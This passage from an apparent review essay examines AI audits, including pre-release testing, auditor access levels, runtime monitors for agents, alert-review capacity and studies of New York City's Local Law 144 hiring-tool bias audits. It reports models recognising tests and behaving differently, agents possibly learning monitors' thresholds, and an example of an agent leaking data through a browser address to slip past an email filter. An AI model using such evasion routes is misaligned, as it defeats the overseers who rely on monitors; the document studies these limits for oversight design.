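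Replaying old conversations is the best available answer to the complaint that tests do not resemble use, but a model's behaviour can still drift after release. In the same data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time. Old conversations cannot show what a model will do with tools that did not exist when people wrote them. Replays are also unlikely to catch very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would have only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a million replays.

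The method also depends on records of an earlier system in use, which usually only the developer has. When the researchers used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates would still be useful to an outside auditor. For agents, the replay has to include the tools, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses. With enough background material, another model could no longer distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

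### Tests that the model recognises

Some models can detect when they are being tested and then behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as increasingly common and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. AISI reports the same trend among the most capable models.

The rule of three does not help if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because further tests of the same kind only confirm how it behaves under test. The remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from use. Replayed conversations help with this, since they were far closer to real traffic than conventional tests were by Williams and colleagues' measures. The experts whom AISI interviewed disagreed about how far a release decision can rely on staged scenarios meant to expose hidden misbehaviour. Even so, AISI judges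 that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, so it would be premature to discard the tests.

Even though a simple scoring tool can't recognize that it is being tested, its maker can design it to pass. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal as a case of a manufacturer engineering its products to pass a test. A provider that knows which applications an auditor will submit can prepare the tool for those applications.

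### What auditors can see

How much an auditor can find out also depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal | What may stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Submit inputs and read outputs | Failures the auditor thinks to look for; unequal results between groups | Rare failures; the reasons behind an output |
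| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible answers | How close the model came to a harmful answer it did not give | Most of the model's internal workings |
| White-box | Inspect all the internals and retrain the model | Weaknesses that are hard to find by trial; abilities that safety training has only suppressed | How the developer built the model, and why |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Where a fault came from; shortcuts in development; what the developer knew | How the finished system behaves, unless the auditor can also test it |

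Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and staff interviews to the last row. These can show, for example, whether managers learned of a bad test result before they approved a release.

Testing only a hiring tool's outputs may mislead an auditor. According to Casper and colleagues, a system can pass simple statistical tests for equal treatment while its underlying reasoning remains biased. They use flattery to illustrate what access to a model's internals can add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for signs of this in sample conversations, while white-box access makes it possible to check whether the model's internal state records the user's politics at all. If it does not, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than any collection of sample answers.

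However, methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues thought the methods available at the time could not support confident claims about how a model would behave outside a test. AISI now lists probing internals, alongside behavioural tests, among the techniques developers use.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, because the system's outputs are concrete evidence of what it does, while documents only describe what the developer did or meant to do. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access in addition to queries. The practical disagreement is with developers who offer only queries.

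Outside auditors often still have limited access to models and little time to test them. In 2024 Casper and colleagues found that outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026) found some improvement, but outside evaluators still commonly had days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues therefore rate access to the model, information about it and time separately, and combine them into three levels. The lowest level provides queries and minimal information, which they think may be enough for a minor update. The highest provides full access and comprehensive information, and is meant for models whose abilities have jumped or whose release depends on the result.

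Outsiders without access before release have to test the public product. Its safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may keep the sample too small for a reliable result. If an auditor can send only 500 queries and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3 in 500, even if the queries represent real use well.

Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will lead to leaks of their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their analyses through a restricted interface, without copying the model, or work at the developer's site under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors routinely handle secrets. Charnock and colleagues concede that some of the technical safeguards are still cumbersome for the largest models.

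### The case for acting before release

Sharkey and colleagues argue for acting before there is evidence from use, even though clean tests prove little about rare failures. They trace harm back through a chain of causes. A system affects the world through its behaviour, which depends on its abilities, tendencies and affordances. Abilities and tendencies come from training, which depends on data and computing power. People's decisions about training, security, release and governance shape all of these. An auditor can examine each link to find a source of risk "before the damage materializes".

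The argument is strongest where damage is permanent, for instance if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A developer also cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. But irreversible harm also raises the standard of proof. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts out undecided and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, this regulator needs 915 tests without a failure, and for a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 92,000. Fixed lists of prompts are least informative about the rare, catastrophic failures that make early action seem urgent.

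Regulators and developers can act on uncertainty without waiting for proof. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models were dangerous, but the companies could no longer claim they were safe in this respect. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, so this kind of caution is easier to defend when the safeguard imposes little burden and can be withdrawn.

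Whoever controls a system also has the most leverage over it at release. Until then the developer can refuse to release it, limit its tools or offer it to a few trusted users. Afterwards, millions of people may depend on it. Sharkey and colleagues propose releasing in stages, with an audit before each one. They also concede that the line between training and release matters only because it roughly matches what a system can affect. Giving a chatbot access to its users' bank accounts a year after release is a more important change than the release itself. The developer's leverage is therefore a reason to audit before every large increase in what a system can affect, of which public release is usually the largest.

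The leverage that testing before release provides also has to be used. Sharkey and colleagues see little purpose in testing for dangerous abilities unless a bad result triggers an enforceable response, such as a halt to training. Under the EU's rules, a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk system that fails its assessment. For the most capable general models, Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a remaining risk is acceptable.

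Faults are also easier to repair before release. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a developer correcting a model in use has to work quickly, which rules out retraining it from scratch. Bengio and colleagues add that such corrections disrupt the organisations that rely on the system. If the provider of the hiring tool finds a fault before sale, it fixes one product, but after sale every customer may also have to stop hiring during the repair and review past rejections. This is a good reason to look hard for the faults that tests are good at finding, mostly common ones, but a poor reason to keep testing for a one-in-a-million failure, because each further search costs more and delays the system's benefits.

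The last argument is that only an audit at the source can reveal the causes of problems. Casper and colleagues point to researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual content, including images of child abuse, that earlier users had overlooked. Nobody could have reliably inferred the datasets' contents from a model's answers.

Auditors who find a flaw in a model's training data may not be able to predict its effect. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers still understand little about how training data and design choices affect fairness in a finished product. A flaw in the data may disappear in later training, or do harm only in one use. Removing it can also do harm. For example, a model that can no longer produce racist language may also be unable to find the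 clauses in old property deeds that barred people from a home because of their race. Raman and colleagues therefore want developers to study these links and disclose what they know, and deployers to test the model in their own setting.

An auditor can also look for the causes even a year after release if the provider keeps its training data and records, which European authorities have the power to demand. But if the auditor finds the causes before release, the provider can change the data and retrain the tool before it rejects anyone.

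## What observation during operation can and cannot establish

Records of a system in use come from the cases it actually handles, so they avoid the main weakness of tests, which is that their designers have to guess those cases. Software that checks an agent's actions before they are carried out can also stop some of them. How well observation works depends on the information available to the software when it checks an action, and on how many cases it takes for a problem to appear.

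### From a proposed action to a decision

The most exact account of governance at runtime is the policy function of Kaptein and colleagues, which returns the probability that an agent's next step would break a rule. An agent's *execution path* is the list of steps it has taken on a task, with the type, input and output of each. Suppose the agent has completed i steps, which form the path Pᵢ, and now proposes a step s\*. Before s\* runs, each policy j computes

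πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here A is the agent's identity and registered purpose. Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, such as a log of which agents have opened which confidential data.

Suppose a hiring agent has read a sick-leave file that the employer rates 8 out of 10 for sensitivity, and now proposes to email an outside recruiter. One of the paper's sample policies scores the email by dividing the highest sensitivity rating so far by the maximum possible rating, which gives 0.8. If the agent had read only a job advertisement rated 1, the same email would score 0.1.

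The software then combines the scores into v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is meant to be the probability that the step breaks at least one policy. Depending on v, it lets the step pass, blocks it and ends the task, or pauses the task, for instance to ask a person. The organisation sets the thresholds on v so that its agents do as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit. The limit alone would not be enough, because software that blocked every step would meet it.

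The formula gives the true probability only if the policies' violations are independent. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, but if all twenty react to the same feature of the action, the real risk may be close to 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet calibrated such scores. Calibration would require many recorded runs that people have labelled as violations or not. The working version they describe, built by a company where two of them work, uses the scores only to rank concerns by seriousness.

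Only interception can prevent a violation. Software that receives logs afterwards can still detect one, raise an alert and stop the agent from starting its next task. An organisation that rents an agent from another company may have to rely on logs, because some services provide no way to intercept.

Interception can also come too early. Suppose a manager approves a payment at nine, the supplier loses its approved status at ten, and the agent pays at eleven. The software in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane and Yerramsetti, 2026) ties each approval to the facts behind it and rechecks them just before the action. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, it identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held back 14 of the actions and compensated for the one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck anything, so the replay demonstrates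 the mechanism but does not measure how often a real company would need it.

A policy's answer can also depend on where the agent's action is intercepted. Operators can put the check in the agent's own code, in a proxy on its network connection, or in a hook that runs before each use of a tool. Many combine these and assume that the policy will give the same answer at every point. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) explains that it may not, because the code at one point may turn the action into a different query for the policy. For example, a check in the agent's code might receive "send the shortlist to the hiring manager", while the proxy receives only a web request to some address.

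Automatic checks take little time. According to *SARC*, simple ones take between microseconds and a few milliseconds, while a strong language model can take tens of seconds to choose its next step. The prototype in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) decides in under a millisecond. Delay is mainly a problem when the software has to wait for a person.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

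*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* offers criteria for enforcing a rule at runtime that reduce to four conditions: the software can observe the relevant event beforehand, the rule is determinate, an interruption is tolerable, and a later review could not undo the harm. The paper applies them to an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved suppliers may receive orders" and "purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval" are good candidates for runtime enforcement. "Supplier rankings should be fair, explainable and contestable" is a poor one, and the paper leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

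The conditions build on older work in computer security. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor knows only what the program has done so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule has three features:

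1. Each run of the program complies or fails by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that follows can repair the breach. Otherwise the monitor would have to tolerate the breach in the hope of a repair, and the program might stop before the repair came.
3. Every breach shows after a finite number of steps, so that there is a definite point at which to halt.

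Rules of this kind require that some bad thing never happens, and computer scientists call them *safety properties*. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second. Kaptein and colleagues want the same kind of rule for agents.

The theorem sorts the rules an employer might want for a hiring agent as follows.

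| Rule | What reveals a breach | Can a monitor prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No message leaves the company after the agent has opened a personnel file | The steps of one run, up to the message | Yes, by refusing the message |
| Every applicant gets an answer within 30 days | One run, on day 31 | It can detect the breach, but halting the agent produces no answer |
| Health records must not influence scores | A comparison with the score the applicant would have got if the records had been different | Only through a stricter rule, such as never opening the records |
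| The tool shortlists men and women at similar rates | Many decisions taken together | No, because no single decision breaks the rule |

The second row shows that the three features are necessary but not sufficient. Without the 30-day limit, the rule would not even be a safety property, because an answer could still come at any later time. The third row shows the usual way around the theorem, which is to enforce a stricter rule. Schneider warns that a stricter rule also forbids harmless behaviour. For example, an agent that may never open health records cannot use one to arrange a wheelchair-accessible interview.

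The first two conditions in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, an observable event and a determinate rule, are practical versions of Schneider's limits. The other two concern whether the benefits of enforcement outweigh its burdens, which cannot be determined by a theorem.

### Unequal treatment is a property of many decisions

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) supplied the theory for rules like the one in the last row. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted *sets* of runs, so it applies to the system's behaviour as a whole. One example is a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs. Nobody can tell from a single three-second response whether the system breaks that limit, because the mean depends on all the other responses too. Similarly,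 the rejection of one woman may be correct, and whether it belongs to a pattern of unequal treatment depends on what happened to everyone else.

Clarkson and Schneider note that a statistic computed *within* one run is an ordinary property, so a monitor could enforce such a rule if the employer treated a year of hiring as one run. The monitor would block any rejection that would push the women's rate below a limit. But it would then decide one applicant's case based on what had happened to other women before her, and the rate might have recovered the following week without intervention. The statistic is a good reason to review the tool, but not to change a particular decision.

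The software can detect one form of unequal treatment from a single application. It can run the tool twice, changing only the first name, and hold the decision if the scores differ. This catches a tool that scores applicants differently because of their names, but not one that marks them down for career breaks, which women take more often.

For everything else the employer needs numbers. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women. If it in fact treated both alike, chance alone would still produce some gap, with a typical size (the *standard error*) of

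√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the overall share shortlisted, here 25.5%, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women. With 100 applicants in each group, the standard error is 6.2 percentage points, so the gap of nine points is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error falls to just under two points and the same gap is 4.6 standard errors, which chance would produce about four times in a million. In both cases the women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the four-fifths that American regulators use as a rule of thumb.

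A nine-point gap between two groups reaches about two standard errors, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, with around 180 applicants in each group. An employer with 5,000 applicants a year, half of them women, has that many in less than four weeks. Even then, a tool with a true gap of nine points would reach the threshold only about half the time, because the observed gap varies around the true one. For a minority group that submits two applications a week, reaching the threshold would take about a year. The provider can reach it sooner by pooling data from all its customers, but pooling can hide a problem that only one employer has.

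Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If the employer tests each week's applicants separately at the conventional 5% significance threshold, a perfectly even-handed tool has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but means a real gap takes longer to detect.

Statistics from operation also do not show what caused a gap. The women may have applied for different posts, or the tool may undervalue their experience, and somebody has to investigate. Nor do the records show whether the tool rejected applicants who would have performed well, because they cover only the performance of people who were hired. A test on old applications has the same limitation unless someone has judged those applications independently.

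### How many alerts people can review

Rare harms create a different difficulty, because even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones would catch nine of the ten, but it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people. Because fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, reviewers may also start to dismiss them by habit.

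Most of the alerts are false because harm is rare, not because the monitor is bad. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, over a hundred times lower than assumed. The assumed detection rate may also be too high. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* cites a benchmark called WebGuard, in which leading models of the time, without specialised safeguards, recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on the web. Published results for purpose-built monitors are hard to compare. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that the developers of these tools each introduced their own benchmark, and that most tested their tools against deliberate attacks rather than ordinary mistakes.

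Still, the calculation is a weaker objection than it seems, because people do not have to review every alert. If the software blocks whatever it flags, it will stop one harmless action in a thousand. This matters little when the agent can try another way or ask again later, but it is serious when the blocked action is a dose of insulin.

A second automatic check can also reduce the number of alerts. If it keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones, reviewers can check the remaining 58 or so alerts a day, eight of them real, in under three hours. The company then misses two harmful actions a day instead of one. This works only if the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first.

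*SARC* models the remaining reviews as a queue. If the 1,009 alerts arrive at random around the clock, there are about 42 an hour, and a reviewer who needs three minutes for each can clear 20. The backlog grows without limit with two reviewers on duty, but with three, the paper's formula gives an average wait of less than two minutes. A small change in the number of alerts or reviewers can therefore determine whether oversight works. A real fault would also probably set off many alerts at once rather than a steady flow.

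*SARC* compares the wait for a person's approval with the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, approval is no real safeguard, and the software should refuse the action by default. The paper also recommends setting each check's sensitivity according to the type of rule. A check for a strict prohibition should miss few violations, even if that means false alarms, while a check that calls in a person should be only as sensitive as the number of available reviewers allows.

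### Who is in a position to observe

A monitor may not cover everything an agent does. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of a company that filters its agent's outgoing emails for confidential data. The agent writes the data into a web address and opens that address in its browser, which the filter does not cover.

McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of n actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 actions. But this assumes that every action independently has a 1% chance of escaping the monitor. An agent that uses the same monitored tool 100 times is monitored every time, while an agent that is blocked and looks for another route may quickly find one the monitor doesn't cover. The calculation is therefore a reason not to trust high coverage, but it doesn't estimate the risk for any real system.

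McCann proposes building agents whose code can only request effects on the outside world, with a single gate carrying them out, so that no action can bypass the gate. McCann concedes that companies would have to rebuild most existing agents. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a more modest version, confining code-writing agents to a closed environment where every call they make is visible.

McCann also appeals to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This rules out certifying arbitrary agent code in advance. The theorem is a weaker objection to a monitor that checks one proposed action against a clear rule, because the monitor does not have to predict what the rest of the program will do. McCann's own gate relies on this difference.

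Parties outside the company that runs the agent see less of what it does. The provider of the underlying language model sees the text that goes in and out, but often not what the deployer's software does with it. The deployer sees the effects on its own business, but nothing of the provider's other customers. An auditor or authority sees what the provider or the deployer has kept. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compiled the providers' documentation as of May 2026. By default, OpenAI kept the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days, and Google kept its own for 90 days. OpenAI's customers could also arrange for it to keep no data. An auditor who checks once a year therefore cannot rely on the model provider for records.

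Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI while it runs, from usage records and reasoning traces to output filters and off-switches. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Ansari rated 13 as adequate against ordinary users with few resources, but none as adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and 17 as plainly inadequate in that case. These are one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked only how ready seven of the mechanisms were for use, and agreed on five. The pattern is still easy to explain, because nearly all the mechanisms work through the provider's platform, which someone running the model elsewhere doesn't use.

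Anyone who downloads a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is in the same position as that state. A copy on a private computer sends no records to its developer, and Ansari notes that no shared system exists for monitoring such copies. The owner can also retrain the model to remove the refusals its developer built in. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or a limit on which tools it can use, can survive retraining, but only if someone other than the owner operates them.

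This is a serious gap for governments that worry about deliberate misuse, and it strengthens the case for testing a model before its developer publishes the weights. It matters much less for a law-abiding employer, which can record every input, output and action when it runs a downloaded model on its own servers. The employer can even examine the model's internal workings, which a customer of a closed model usually cannot do. It loses only the provider's ability to see activity across many customers. Misuse also leaves traces elsewhere. For example, a bank can still check a payment that an unmonitored agent tries to make.

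Good observation also conflicts with privacy. To detect whether an agent leaked a medical record, the monitor has to recognise the record, and its log may contain a copy. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping decisions and scores, which auditors can read freely, separate from the content itself, which investigators may open only after an incident. This helps inside one company, but not with proposals for authorities or providers to monitor how people use AI in general. Ansari considers such monitoring legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and finds it unsettled whether privacy law permits it at the level of detail enforcement would need.

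### Wrong rules, unreliable judges and unused dashboards

A monitor that observes everything an agent does can still enforce the wrong rule. *SARC* turns the AI Act's Article 14, on human oversight, into a rule that a purchasing agent's orders of €50,000 or more must wait for a person to respond and lapse if nobody does within ten minutes. Neither figure is in the law. Unless the rule added up related orders, an agent could split an €80,000 order into two of €40,000 and comply without any human oversight.

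The paper's suggestion for hiring is to bar information about protected characteristics, such as sex, from the tool's inputs and to send decisions to hire, promote or dismiss to a person. A monitor can enforce that bar perfectly, but the tool may still shortlist 30% of men and 21% of women, because it can infer sex from career breaks or hobbies. The log would show a year of full compliance with the rule, even though the obligation behind it, not to disadvantage women, had not been met.

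*SARC* acknowledges this limit. In 50 runs of its simulated purchasing task, the software let through no violations of strict rules as long as the rules were exact. Violations rose as the author added more errors to the rules or their enforcement. The paper therefore recommends that every rule have an owner, a date and a record of who approved it, so that lawyers can revise it when courts read the law differently. Such revisions keep rules current, but finding out whether a rule serves its purpose requires evidence about outcomes, such as the selection rates.

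Agents may also learn to work around rules. Kaptein and colleagues assumed in March 2026 that current agents do not plan their steps to stay under a monitor's thresholds, and called the assumption fragile. Some models already recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a model might also learn to recognise which actions a monitor allows.

When applying a rule takes judgement, developers often use a second language model as the judge. It can read every email an agent writes, which no person could, but someone has to test it first. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four models small enough to run on a laptop assess 49 cases with reference answers on matters such as data protection. The models agreed with these answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Larger models may well do much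 better. The result is a reason to measure a judge's accuracy on the rule it will apply, and again after any change to its instructions.

Judges can also share the faults of the system they assess. Dussert cites research by Xu and colleagues in which language models evaluating job applications systematically favoured those written by a model of their own family. An employer that checked its screening tool with a judge from the same family might miss this bias. Dussert proposes using several different judges and sending the cases they disagree on to a person, which works as long as the judges do not all share a preference.

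*SARC* advises against asking a language model for a verdict before each action, because the call is slow and the answer may vary between calls. Slowness matters less in a nightly review of the day's emails, where nothing waits for the answer.

Finally, somebody has to act on the monitoring results. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that many organisations track errors and differences between groups on dashboards without deciding which figure would lead them to restrict or withdraw a system. Alsayed, who runs a firm that offers AI assurance, wants each result to move the system into a defined state, such as ready for use, restricted or under reassessment. An employer can do a simple version of this without new software by writing down a rule beforehand. If the gap between men and women exceeds two standard errors, over at least 180 applicants of each, the personnel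 manager must investigate within a week, and the tool must stop sending rejections until the investigation is complete.

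## Studies of audit requirements in practice

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have many of their hiring tools audited yearly for bias, measuring how differently the tools treat groups of applicants. No other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial AI systems. Researchers and state officials have since examined how employers, auditors and the city carried out the law. Their findings give critics of audits a good deal of support, but mostly point to causes of the problems other than the timing of the audits.

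### What Local Law 144 demands

An employer may use an automated employment decision tool in New York City only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's summary of the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department enforces these duties. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day.

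Many hiring tools fall outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's judgement. If a recruiter approves every shortlist the tool produces, but the employer maintains that the score is one of several equally weighted factors, the law does not apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

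The audit consists mostly of simple arithmetic. The auditor works out the share of applicants that the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, and then divides each share by the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. Under the *four-fifths rule*, American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, though it does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

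Some tools only score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows 0.70 meets the audit requirement by posting the figure, and may keep using the tool. Publication was meant to let applicants avoid biased tools and give employers a reason to buy fairer ones. Other laws, enforced by other agencies, still prohibit discrimination. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) describes New York's regime as establishing compliance with a procedure and leaving the remedy to other mechanisms.

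### Looking for audits as a job seeker would

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in the autumn of 2023. The employers were a random sample from a list based mainly on where Cornell graduates had found work, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 a notice, including 11 that had posted both.

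The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by posting no audit. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. They can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a non-compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

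Some evidence suggests that employers hold back bad results. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people in New York's audit industry for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, but nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found in published reports were above 0.80. One employer had taken its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.80 in two demographic areas.

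Employers have a financial motive to ignore the law rather than publish an unfavorable audit. The researchers calculate that ignoring it costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether its applicants fared better, since no law requires employers to publish the same ratios for human screeners. For the same reason, an applicant who found an audit report could not tell whether a human review would be better.

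### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every bias audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The city keeps no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of position. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Some employers had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

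In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. These results can be reconciled with the earlier study's. A single audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can affect a large share of the audits, and Gerchick and colleagues had a larger and later sample. The audits revealed possible discrimination, but the law did not require anyone to act on it.

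The figures are often unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women state their sex, the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 270 of the women, and another 300 applicants do not state theirs. The published ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.90. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 20.8% (270 out of 1,300) and the ratio to 0.69. If the tool shortlisted all 300 women instead, the ratio would be 1.46.

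Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check this way might really be below 0.80. If the applicants whose group is unknown have the same mix of groups as the rest, the share falls to 28%. The 28% figure is more realistic, and it still means a published ratio above 0.80 is often weak evidence of equal treatment.

The source of the data raises further doubts. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and another 16% used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few records of its own. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios had no connection with the tool. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same product. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others seem to contain results from the same analyses. An applicant to one of these companies cannot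 tell how much of the data came from that company, or whether its cut-off was higher than the others'.

For tools that score applicants, the median is a poor stand-in for the cut-off an employer really uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of men and 46% of women then score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.85, the only ratio the law requires the auditor to report. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, about 6% of men and 4% of women get through, and the ratio is 0.66.

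Despite these gaps, some auditors and vendors drew broad conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. By contrast, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on practitioners' experience of testing for bias, considers purely mathematical measures insufficient to capture the effects of bias or prevent discriminatory outcomes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law also does not specify whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the tool alone will miss any bias the recruiter adds after using it.

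### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells the audits the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so they have an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

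The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32, they found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although it acknowledged having limited technical expertise.

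The 17 are *possible* violations, and the department declined to commit to investigating them all. But the comparison probably understates the problem, because the 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Both reviews therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and neither could show how many others should have published an audit but did not.

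Published accounts disagree about how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt write that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The review of the 32 companies partly supports Timko and Schmidt, since the department did not wait for complaints about each one. The department cited a lack of resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

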